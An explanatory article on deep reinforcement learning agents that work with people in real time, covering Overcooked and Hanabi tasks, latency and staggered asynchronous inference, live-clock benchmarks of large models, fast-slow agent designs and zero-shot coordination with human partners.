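# Deep reinforcement learning agents that work with people in real time: what deployment requires

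## What makes a learned agent a partner

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions and stores what it learns in a neural network. Such agents have beaten expert human players at Go, Dota and StarCraft. In a smaller body of research, the agent works with a person rather than against one, in settings such as a shared kitchen in a video game, a cockpit, or the controls of an assistive device. The two work on the same task while the situation keeps changing.

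An agent needs more than skill at the task to be a good partner. The person working with it must also be able to work out what it is doing, rely on it where it is reliable, and stop it.

### How the agent learns

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a standard test task, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two chefs share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and the pair tries to serve as many as possible before time runs out. At every step, each chef can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. Human players in *CooT*'s experiments (2025) used the arrow keys and the space bar. The chefs cannot stand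 on the same square, so they can block each other.

The positions of the chefs, the contents of the pots and everything else that matters for what happens next make up the *state*. The points are the *reward*. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The aim, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards:

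$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all sources of randomness. Training gives the agent rewards without labeling the correct actions, so the training method must determine which earlier actions led to the rewards.

One classic method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the correction that follows each step:

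$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket is what the step now seems to be worth minus the earlier estimate. Early programs kept these estimates in a table with an entry for each state and action. Large or continuous problems have too many states for a table, so "deep" versions of the method use a neural network instead, which generalises to states not seen in training. Other methods, including the one Carroll and colleagues used, train a network to output the probability of each action directly.

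Learning by trial and error takes many trials, so agents train in simulation. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, ran 4,096 kitchens in parallel on a single graphics processor, at around 30,000 frames a second. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between people for each kitchen layout, or 18,000 time steps. A simulator as fast as Zhang's would run that many in under a second. This gap explains why the agent's training partner is nearly always another program.

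An untrained agent pressing buttons at random almost never serves a soup, so Carroll and colleagues also gave small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and reduced these rewards to zero as training went on.

Training produces a long list of numbers. Carroll's network was small, but its three convolutional layers alone, which scan the kitchen grid for patterns, contain more than 23,000 adjustable weights. No single weight stands for "let the person with the soup go first". If the policy were a table, a person could look up an entry, but the complexity of the network's computation removes that transparency, as *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) observes. People also can't safely assume that the agent reasons as they do. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024),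 learned strategies often differ substantially from the causal approach a human would take.

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining why learned agents act as they do. Some train a policy that is readable from the start, such as a set of rules or a decision tree. Others fit a readable copy to the finished network, but the copy is informative only to the extent that it imitates the original. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a tree policy in Overcooked.

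### Two policies, one score

The formula for $V_\pi$ has one agent in it. With a second decision-maker in the kitchen, the standard description is a two-player cooperative Markov game, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$\langle \mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},R,\rho_0,H\rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions available to each player. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and both players' actions. The reward $R$ also depends on the state and both actions, and both players receive the same amount. $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $H$ is the horizon, the point at which the game ends.

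Call the agent's policy $\pi_c$ (c for cooperator) and its partner's $\pi_p$. The expected return of the pair is

$$S(\pi_c,\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0,b_0)+R(s_1,a_1,b_1)+\dots+R(s_H,a_H,b_H)\big]$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$ and $b_t$ is its partner's. In words: let the two policies play from a random start to the end, add up the shared reward, and average over many games.

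$S$ takes two arguments, the agent and its partner, so how good an agent is depends on who it works with. An agent can score very highly with a copy of itself, $S(\pi,\pi)$, but agents trained only with copies of themselves often do badly with people.

A human's mistake helps the agent in a competitive game but hurts both players in a cooperative one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative one, the agent expects the human to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

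A further difficulty is that a cooperating team can get stuck in a poor equilibrium, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium policy carries a guarantee about the worst case. Equilibrium policies in cooperative games carry no such guarantee. If nobody on a team shares information or listens for it, the team does poorly but is still in equilibrium, because a player who starts talking will be ignored and one who starts listening will have nothing to hear.

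### What counts as real-time collaboration

A cooperative Markov game could describe two people playing cards by post. Real-time collaboration is narrower, and three conditions pick it out:

1. The world does not pause while anyone decides.
2. Both parties act at once.
3. Each one's best action depends on what the other does.

Formally, the third means that the $\pi_c$ that maximises $S(\pi_c,\pi_p)$ changes when $\pi_p$ changes. The second appears in the transition function, which depends on both actions together. The formal model leaves out the first, because its game advances only once both actions have been chosen, however long that takes. In a live session of Overcooked, a chef whose player hesitates stands still while the soup cooks and the clock runs.

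Overcooked therefore meets all three conditions, though how fully it meets the third depends on the kitchen's layout. In the layout called Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a dish alone, because each can reach only some of what the recipe needs. In Counter Circuit, a pair does best by passing onions across a counter, but one chef could carry them around it. A high team score is evidence of coordination only if the task requires coordination. Teams of people and AI had done well at Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that the AI's individual ability might explain those results.

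Hanabi, the other standard test, is a card game for two to five players, with 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour in ascending order. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, a player points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand, which uses up one of eight tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero, and a perfect score is 25.

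There are never enough hint tokens to tell everyone everything, so good players read meaning into the choice of hint. For example, a player told only that one card is red may infer that it is playable, because otherwise nobody would have used a token on it. The third condition holds here about as strongly as it can, since a hint's usefulness depends entirely on how the listener interprets it. The first two conditions fail because players take turns and the game doesn't change while they think. Results from Hanabi are therefore evidence about whether partners understand each other, but not about whether an agent can keep up in real time.

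An ordinary chatbot does not meet the same two conditions either. It answers only after the user has finished typing, and the conversation does not change while either side prepares a reply. A chatbot that edits a document while its user works on the same page comes closer to meeting them.

Driver assistance varies with the function. A lane-keeping system that applies torque to the steering wheel while the driver is also holding it passes on all counts: the road keeps coming, both are steering, and the right amount of torque depends on what the driver's hands are doing. An automatic emergency brake acts in an unpausing world too, but it may be the only party acting. (Many such systems involve no reinforcement learning. The conditions concern the activity, and how the controller was made is a separate matter.)

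Much of what researchers call human-AI teaming would also fail the test. In *AI as Collaborative Partner*, Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues (2025) describe a field in which people mostly supervise agents that follow orders, the two divide the work superficially, and they take turns communicating.

### Two older lists of requirements

Long before Carroll's chefs, researchers who studied cockpits and command posts had asked what people need from a machine they work beside. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) started with how people work together. They argue that the parties to a joint activity must agree, often tacitly, to work together, which they call the Basic Compact. The parties must also be able to predict one another, direct one another, and maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

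The ten challenges apply this to machines. An agent must (1) keep to the compact, including by giving notice when it cannot do its part, (2) model what the others intend and whether they are in trouble, and be (3) predictable and (4) directable. It must (5) make its status and intentions obvious and (6) interpret the others' signals. It must also be able to (7) negotiate goals, (8) plan collaboratively, (9) help direct attention to what matters and (10) limit the effort that coordination takes.

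An example from aviation shows why several of these matter. When ice on the wings makes lift uneven, automation can compensate without the crew noticing. The crew finds out only when the system nears the limit of what it can correct, and then takes over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off too soon or too late. Klein and colleagues also noted that the more a machine adapts to its operator, the harder it may be to predict, and the less willing the operator may be to adapt in return. This trade-off applies fairly strongly to learned agents. The paper's argument is based on field observation and earlier studies, with no new experiment.

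The paper recommends directing agents through "policies", meaning limits that people set on a machine's behaviour and can change while it runs. This differs from a policy in reinforcement learning, which is produced by training and which no one can correct by editing a line.

A decade later, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, tried to turn such principles into something an engineer could build from. They start from interdependence, the relationships that parties rely on to manage what each needs from the other. Some of these are hard: the robot cannot open the door, so someone else must. Others are soft, meaning useful but optional, like telling a colleague that you are running late. Johnson and colleagues think the soft ones often separate great teams from good ones. Supporting either kind comes down to three requirements:

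- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and of what the other knows about the task and surroundings.
- Predictability: each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, by command, suggestion or warning.

All three apply in both directions, and the designer aims to provide enough of each for the task, since too much information can be as bad as too little. Johnson and colleagues present as an example their results in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries competed at three tasks. The contest compared whole teams, so it cannot isolate how much the design method contributed.

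Set against the three conditions for real-time collaboration, the two lists yield most of what such an agent needs.

| What the agent must do | Among the ten challenges | Among the three coactive requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Act in time | no direct counterpart | no direct counterpart |
| Coordinate with people it has never met | compact (1), predictability (3) | predictability |
| Infer what a person intends, and adapt | models of others (2), reading signals (6) | observability, predictability |
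| Show what it is about to do | status and intentions (5), attention (9) | observability, predictability |
| Attract the right amount of trust | no direct counterpart | no direct counterpart |
| Share control of an action | goal negotiation (7), collaborative planning (8) | directability |
| Stop or give way on command | directability (4) | directability |

Timing comes from the first condition. Klein and colleagues count time among the costs of coordination, and Johnson and colleagues count it among a robot's resources, but neither group treats speed of response as a requirement in itself. The 2004 paper mentions trust only in passing, noting that people readily trust simple mechanisms but withhold trust from complex agents. Trust needs separate treatment when nobody can read the agent's policy. The tenth challenge, cost, applies to the whole table. For example, Retzlaff and colleagues want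 explanations during deployment to be fast, concise and unobtrusive because a person in the middle of a task has little attention to spare.

The old requirements still hold for today's language-model agents. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distills 14 principles for such agents from 106 papers. They include making the agent's intentions visible and letting the user override it at any point. They also include consistency, which the paper ranks above accuracy because people can learn to work around an error that recurs in the same way but cannot adapt to a random one.

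### Teammate or tool

People have long disagreed about whether such a system should be called a "teammate". Johnson and colleagues want robots to behave less like remote-controlled tools and more like interdependent teammates. They argue that dividing a job into parts and assigning them misses the work that people and machines have to do together. Defenders of the word often point to search-and-rescue dogs, which people count as part of the team even though dogs lack human cognition. The analogy appears in *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a human-factors society's forum.

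Critics object that calling an agent a partner overstates what it can do. "Robots fail as teammates", wrote Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, whom the book extract *Hitting the Books* quotes with approval. They argued that the label implies a robot can fill a human role and encourages people to treat it accordingly. The extract adds that social robots do not necessarily work best just because people respond socially to robots. A designer fixed on imitating a colleague may neglect what computers do well, such as superhuman sensing and displays dense with information. Only experiments on particular tasks can show whether this approach hurts performance.

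The dog analogy shows that a team member need not think like a person, but rescue dogs train for a long time with their handlers, so it doesn't show that a new agent can join a team without preparation. Despite their optimistic title, Klein and colleagues expected that agents might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking instructions too literally and missing nuance.

Part of the trouble is that "team" covers too many things. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers and found five distinct kinds of team. In one study, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one kind of team to another. They also find that existing definitions do little to help researchers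 tell a teammate from a tool, although interdependence is one of the features the literature uses to distinguish them.

RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?* (November 2026) summarises a paper by ten researchers that splits the question of what makes a system a partner into three: what the system does, how people experience it, and what responsibilities it should have. The answers can differ. A lane-keeping system may act jointly with the driver at every moment, and the driver may experience it as a companion or a nuisance, but neither fact makes it responsible for a crash. In the cooperative Markov game, "partner" concerns only the first question and means whoever supplies the other action in $S(\pi_c,\pi_p)$.

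## Acting in time: latency and pace

Acting in time involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. *Latency* is the time between an observation and the action based on it. *Throughput* is the number of decisions an agent can complete per second. *Pace* is how often it actually acts, which matters to a partner who has to keep up. An agent can have both high latency and high throughput, just as a factory may take a week to build a car and still finish one every minute. Its pace can also be lower than its throughput, as when an agent able to act ten times a second is limited to one action per second.

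Latency itself has parts. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish the wait for a model's response, $L$, from the "action age", $A$, which runs until the response takes effect:

$$L=t^{r}-t^{o},\qquad A=t^{a}-t^{o}$$

Here $t^{o}$ is when the model observes the game, $t^{r}$ is when it responds, and $t^{a}$ is when the game applies the action. $A$ is latency, as defined above. In one of their games of Snake, turning left was safe when the model observed the board. But the response took 824 milliseconds and the game advanced every 667, so the snake moved down a square before it turned left, and the turn killed it.

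### A world that waits

That death could not have happened in most training software. The simulator usually passes the agent a state, stops, and advances one step when the agent returns an action. The agent earns the same reward whether it takes a microsecond or an hour, so scores from such a simulator overstate how well a slow policy will do where events continue while it computes.

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. Two concern time: delays in sensors, actuators and rewards, and the need to supply actions quickly. They trained two strong algorithms to control four simulated bodies, including a walking humanoid, and delayed each action or observation by up to 20 steps. Performance fell as the delay grew, even though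 the agents had trained under the same delays. Late rewards did less harm, because the algorithms could often still link them to the actions that had earned them.

An agent that keeps learning after deployment can also delay its own actions. Yuan and Mahmood (2022), in *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots*, taught a robot arm to follow a target on a screen. When their program alternated between acting and learning, they had to lengthen the interval between actions to 80, 120 or 200 milliseconds, depending on how much computation each update needed. Running the two in parallel kept the interval at 40 milliseconds. How much delay is acceptable depends on the task. In this one, the arm did about as well at 80 milliseconds as at 40, but when updates needed more computation, the alternating version did much worse than the parallel one.

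### Putting the delay into the model

The cooperative Markov game of the previous section has the same flaw as the training loop. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, repaired the single-agent version. In the usual turn-based scheme, the agent chooses an action for the state it has just seen:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

In their real-time scheme, the world moves on under the previous choice while the agent computes the next one:

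$$a_{t+1}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", and $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The lines differ in their first half, where the agent now uses $s_t$ to choose $a_{t+1}$, which takes effect a step later. The policy also needs $a_t$ as an input, because the state alone is no longer enough to predict what comes next. For example, a chef already committed to stepping left will be one square further left when its next action takes effect.

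This scheme gives the agent exactly one step to decide. A faster agent waits for the next step, and a slower one has to split its computation into stages. Ramstedt and Pal showed that the scheme is equivalent to an ordinary decision problem with a constant one-step delay, provided the state includes the action under way. They also tested Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, on simulated control tasks, and its returns were lower in the real-time versions than in the turn-based ones. The algorithm had to learn from data that its actions take effect one step late. Their own algorithm, which has this delay built in, outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in both versions.

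The standard repair for a longer known delay extends the same idea. If an action takes effect $d$ steps after the agent observes the state, the policy receives a *delay-augmented state*:

$$x_t=(s_t,\;a_t,\;a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+d-1})$$

The extra entries are pending actions, which the agent has chosen but which have not yet taken effect. They let the agent work out where it will be when its next action takes effect, but they also make the learning problem larger. Overcooked has six actions, so a six-step delay gives $6^6$, or 46,656, possible queues of pending actions for every state of the kitchen.

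The repair is incomplete when the agent has a partner, because the queue holds only the agent's own moves. The partner's moves during those six steps also matter, but nobody can add them to the state because the partner has not chosen them yet.

### Staggered asynchronous inference

Knowing its pending actions does not let a slow agent act more often. To increase how often an agent can act, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) run several copies of the same model at once, starting them at different times, in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*.

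Their argument begins with *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with an ideal policy that acts at every step. They assume that when the agent has no action ready, the world applies some default, such as standing still. Regret then has three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}}=\Delta_{\text{learn}}+\Delta_{\text{inaction}}+\Delta_{\text{delay}}$$

The first is the price of learning by trial and error, which an agent pays even in a world that waits. The second comes from steps spent on the default. The third comes from acting on old information. Let $\tau$ be the total time, $\tau_M$ the length of one step in the world and $\tau_I$ the time between the agent's actions. In the worst case, where the default is always a poor choice, the inaction term grows in proportion to

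$$\frac{\tau}{\tau_I}\times\frac{\tau_I-\tau_M}{\tau_M}$$

which is the number of decisions multiplied by the number of steps missed per decision.

Take a kitchen with a step of 0.25 seconds and a model that needs 1.5 seconds to choose. A single copy acts once every six steps and misses five. In a one-minute game it makes 40 decisions and leaves the chef on the default for 200 of the 240 steps. More training doesn't help, because the model is no faster at the end of it. With six copies, the schedule runs as follows:

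1. At 0.00 seconds, copy 1 reads the state of the kitchen and starts computing.
2. At 0.25 seconds, copy 2 reads the updated state and starts. Copies 3 to 6 follow at 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25 seconds.
3. At 1.50 seconds, copy 1 delivers its action, reads the state again and starts over.
4. At 1.75 seconds, copy 2 does the same. From here on, an action arrives at every step.

The time between actions is the inference time $\tau_\theta$ divided by the number of copies $N$. Acting at every step requires $N$ to be at least $\tau_\theta/\tau_M$, here 1.5/0.25 = 6. The required number of copies grows linearly with inference time, so a model that took 3 seconds would need 12. The copies must start at staggered times, because if all six started together they would finish together, and five of the six actions would be wasted.

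Real inference times vary, so Riemer and colleagues give two ways to stagger the copies. One makes every copy wait as long as the slowest decision so far has taken, which spaces the actions evenly but needs more copies. The other spaces the actions by the average decision time, which needs fewer copies but makes the intervals uneven and the task harder to learn.

Throughput in the kitchen has now risen from 0.67 actions a second to 4, but latency is still 1.5 seconds. Every action responds to the kitchen as it was six steps ago. The delay term in the regret has a lower bound that grows with

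$$1-p^{\lceil \tau_\theta/\tau_M\rceil}$$

where the exponent is the number of steps that pass during inference, rounded up, and $p$ measures predictability: the probability of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. If the world is deterministic, $p=1$ and the term can vanish. Suppose instead that the partner is the only source of surprise and that $p=0.9$. Over one step the expression equals 0.10. Over six it is about 0.47, and no number of extra copies will reduce it.

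The usual remedy, the queue of pending actions, is not available either, because copies 1 to 3 are still computing their actions when copy 4 starts. In Overcooked, for example, two copies could see an onion on the counter and both choose "interact". The first would pick it up and the second would put it back.

Riemer and colleagues tested the method on Game Boy and Atari games at about 60 frames a second, with networks of up to a billion parameters. In Tetris, networks of a million parameters or more did no better than random play when they computed one action at a time, but with staggered copies, much larger networks still played usefully. The number of copies needed grew roughly linearly with inference time, as predicted. However, each copy had its own processor core, and copies sharing one graphics chip would slow each other down.

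Delayed agents surpassed human scores in the Atari game Krull, which is fairly predictable, but struggled to stay at human level in Boxing, where the opponent behaves erratically. This comparison is the most telling one for collaboration because a human partner is probably closer to the Boxing opponent.

### Large models under a live clock

The problem is severe for large general models because they often take seconds to respond. Several groups measured the effect in 2026 by running the same tasks both with the environment paused while the model responded and with it still running.

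*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) has 100 small visual games built by coding agents. In one, the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The model sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard, and testers can run each game live, slow it down or freeze it while the model thinks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 50 tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. Thirty of the tasks are on imitation websites and 20 are in games. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a shooting game. On its cooperative level, four characters collect coins while turrets fire at them. A separate copy of a model controls each character, and the copies don't exchange messages.

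| Test | Player | World waits | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Welleck, tasks passed | GPT-6 Astra | 75.0% | 9.0% |
| Tang and colleagues, tasks passed | Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | 14.0% |
| Tang and colleagues, tasks passed | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, cooperative score from 0 to 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Wang and colleagues, cooperative score from 0 to 1 | Hand-written bot | 0.33 | 0.34 |

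(The live shooting-game scores are for 40-millisecond steps.)

Aggarwal and Welleck also made a second version of each game, with the same task but no need to act in real time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 66.0% of these, compared with 9.0% of the originals. Slowing the originals down raised its pass rate to 17% at a quarter of normal speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 57% at a sixty-fourth. This is strong evidence that Astra fails mostly because it is slow. That explanation does not fit weak models such as Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model that passed 1% of the originals and only 2% of the versions without time pressure.

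Extra reasoning helps much less when the game keeps running while the agent thinks. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its pass rate from 58% to 75% when the games were paused, but only from 8% to 9% when they ran live. Tang and colleagues used a "token clock", which advances simulated time for each token (word fragment) a model generates, so that fast hardware gives no advantage. On this clock, more reasoning reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30%, though it helped another model, Kimi K3.

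Speed alone isn't enough either. The best success rate in Tang and colleagues' live test was 44%. Jev, which picks from a list of options in under a second, completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts, while Astra completed 36%. On Pan and colleagues' benchmark (also called RealtimeBench, but without the hyphen), models read text descriptions of six kinds of game. GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev in five of the six when the games paused. When the games ran live, it averaged 1.51 on a 100-point scale, compared with Jev's 13.51, and no model averaged more than 16.62.

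In Tang and colleagues' study, 27 people attempted the same tasks as the models. They succeeded in 72.0% of their games, against 31.7% for the best model. Some of that gap arose because the test showed models only one frame a second. People did much worse than the models on the web tasks, which had long and unfamiliar instructions, succeeding in 7.3% against Astra's 52.2%. Aggarwal and Welleck's human comparison used only one person, one of the authors, who solved 9 of 20 games.

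Wang and colleagues report that running the game in real time hurt cooperation most, which their results support only in part. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell 95% with teammates, from 0.78 to 0.04, but it also fell 83% when the model collected coins alone, from 0.93 to 0.16, so most of the loss had nothing to do with coordination. Scores held up better in the competitive levels, though the opponents there were slow models too. Putting one model in charge of all four characters improved teamwork when the game waited for each decision. However, each decision took about one and a half times as long, and the benefit disappeared at 40-millisecond steps. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, and no people took part.

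### A fast policy with a slow adviser

The hand-written bot in the table performed no worse in real time because it decides almost instantly. This suggests using a fast controller to choose every action and a slow model to change how the controller behaves.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, built such a system, DPT-Agent, for a harder version of Overcooked. Players make burgers, but beef can burn and orders can expire, and each step lasts 0.25 seconds. They first tried language models on their own. Small models responded quickly but rarely did anything useful, and large ones chose well but too late. All of them scored below a finite-state machine, a set of hand-written rules for moving from one job to the next.

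DPT-Agent keeps the state machine as its fast part. The state machine picks a job, such as preparing beef, and a path-planning program turns the job into individual moves. Meanwhile, a language model reads the game history, writes down what the human partner seems to be doing, and revises a set of guidelines for the agent. Another call to the model turns these notes into short pieces of code that change the state machine's rules. The agent never waits for the language model, because the state machine keeps running under its current rules until new ones arrive.

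With rule-based partners, the design rescued models that think for a long time. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort scored −43 under ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning and acting, and 55 in DPT-Agent. (Scores can be negative because missed orders cost points.)

The human trial recruited 71 university students, 68 of whom gave usable data. Each student played two games with each of four agents, in random order, in one of two kitchens. All four agents combined the small model GPT-4o-mini with a fast state machine, so the trial tested what different kinds of slow reasoning add, but not whether an agent needs the fast part. In the second kitchen, pairs with DPT-Agent averaged 161 points, against 115 with ReAct and 120 with Reflexion, a method in which the model reviews its own mistakes. These differences are large relative to the standard errors of 8 to 11. In the first kitchen, DPT-Agent's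 lead was much less certain, with 112 points against 99 for ReAct and 98 for Reflexion. Removing the module that infers the partner's intentions lowered the score by about 8 points in each kitchen, a difference that could be due to chance.

DPT-Agent's fast part uses rules that the slow model can rewrite during a game, rather than a deep reinforcement learning policy. A trained network could replace these rules, but the slow model could not rewrite it during a game, so the designers would have to train the network to accept instructions as an extra input.

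A slow model can also help by writing programs that act for it or by reasoning between games. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code, it wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures after each round of play and write instructions for the next, which raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19. In both designs, the agent can act without waiting for the slow model. Wang and colleagues instead gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a memory and several rounds of reasoning before each decision, and at 40-millisecond steps it did worse than without these additions.

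### Too fast for the partner

A small network can have the opposite problem, because it can act at every step of a game and people usually can't. Players in Tang and colleagues' games acted once every 0.87 seconds on average. In a kitchen with 0.25-second steps, an agent that uses every step would move three or four times as often as those players.

The delay argument also applies to the person, whose environment includes the agent. People take about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal, and longer to choose where to carry an onion. The more the agent does in that time, the more out of date the person's plan is when they carry it out. A very fast agent might therefore get more done itself while making its partner less useful.

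No experiment described here tested this by changing an agent's pace without changing its policy. The closest evidence points weakly the other way. In the second burger kitchen, players slightly preferred the version of DPT-Agent without the intention module, which did 62% of the work, compared with 59% for the version with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people like partners who do more. But the difference is small, and an agent can do more of the work without moving faster.

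Some researchers cap an agent's action rate at roughly human speed, as the TALENTS study of adaptive agents did. A cap gives the human partner time to see what the agent did and respond. It also makes experiments easier to interpret, since a fast agent can get a high team score by doing nearly everything itself.

Capping the agent's action rate reduces how much work it gets done. At one action per second in the example kitchen, the agent leaves three of every four steps unused and takes six seconds instead of one and a half to carry an onion six squares. A cap also gives up speed, one of the main reasons to want a machine partner. Limiting how often the agent changes its plan, while letting it walk at full speed, would sacrifice less work and might help the partner just as much. Any sensible limit would exempt emergency actions, for which human reaction time is too slow.

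A capped agent can wait and then choose its action from the latest observation, which adds almost no latency. If it chooses at once and then holds the action back for a second, it has the same pace but acts on old information. The cap should also apply during training. Earlier robotics research that Riemer and colleagues review found that very short intervals between actions make it harder for an agent to learn which action earned a reward, while long ones make it harder to learn to react.

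## Coordinating with people the agent has never met

A *convention* is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can both keep left or both keep right. People learn conventions from those around them. An agent that trains with copies of itself, a method called *self-play*, also develops conventions, but nobody else knows them. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand.

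The goal is *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. One test that is easy to run is *cross-play*, which pairs an agent with partners it did not train with. These partners usually come from running the same training program again from a different random start.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever without talking, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the other is worth 0.9.

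Self-play searches for the policy that scores highest when both players use it:

$$\max_\pi S(\pi,\pi)$$

Any of the nine 1-point levers gives a perfect score, so the agent settles on one of them at random. Two agents that trained separately will therefore match about one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. If both had picked the odd lever, they would have received 0.9 every time. Self-play never settles on that lever, because an agent paired with a copy of itself would gain nothing and lose a tenth of a point by choosing it.

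Hu and colleagues trained self-play agents in 30 separate runs. The agents scored a perfect 1.0 in training but failed when paired with agents from other runs. More training cannot help, because the training score is already at its maximum.

### The 2019 kitchen experiment

Chefs face a similar choice in the Overcooked layout Coordination Ring, where both can circulate clockwise or both counterclockwise. Carroll's self-play agents usually allowed for only one direction in any given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another layout, Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the other.

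Carroll and colleagues asked whether training with a model of a person would prevent this. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Record people playing with each other, and split the games for each kitchen into two halves.
2. Fit a model to each half by *behaviour cloning*, which means learning to predict what a person does next from the current state. One model, $\pi_{BC}$, becomes a training partner. The other is a *human proxy*, kept back to stand in for people in tests.
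3. Train the agent by reinforcement learning with the first model as its partner:

$$\max_{\pi_c} S(\pi_c,\pi_{BC})$$

In most kitchens, an agent trained with the human model from the start never learned to cook well, and the human model earned the reward alone. Carroll and colleagues therefore started with self-play and gradually phased in the human model.

When paired with the human proxy, the self-play agents struggled to do even as well as a cloned human, while the agent trained with a human model did much better. Sixty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, then played with the agents. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent, for 400 time steps per game. The agents had been trained through self-play, in a small population of agents, or with the human model. Those trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and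 roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. Their overall lead was statistically significant over both the self-play agents (p = .01) and the population-trained agents (p < .01).

That result depends partly on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 games as broken or uncooperative, since some players seemed to be obstructing the agent to see what it would do. With those games included, the agent's lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = .06). The two kitchens where the agent had no clear win were also the ones where the model trained to imitate human players performed badly.

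Another possible explanation is that a cloned human, which behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, helps only by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but proposed checking it by training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. Most later methods explore some version of this idea by providing variety without human data. Zhang and colleagues (the group with the 4,096 parallel kitchens) count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked.

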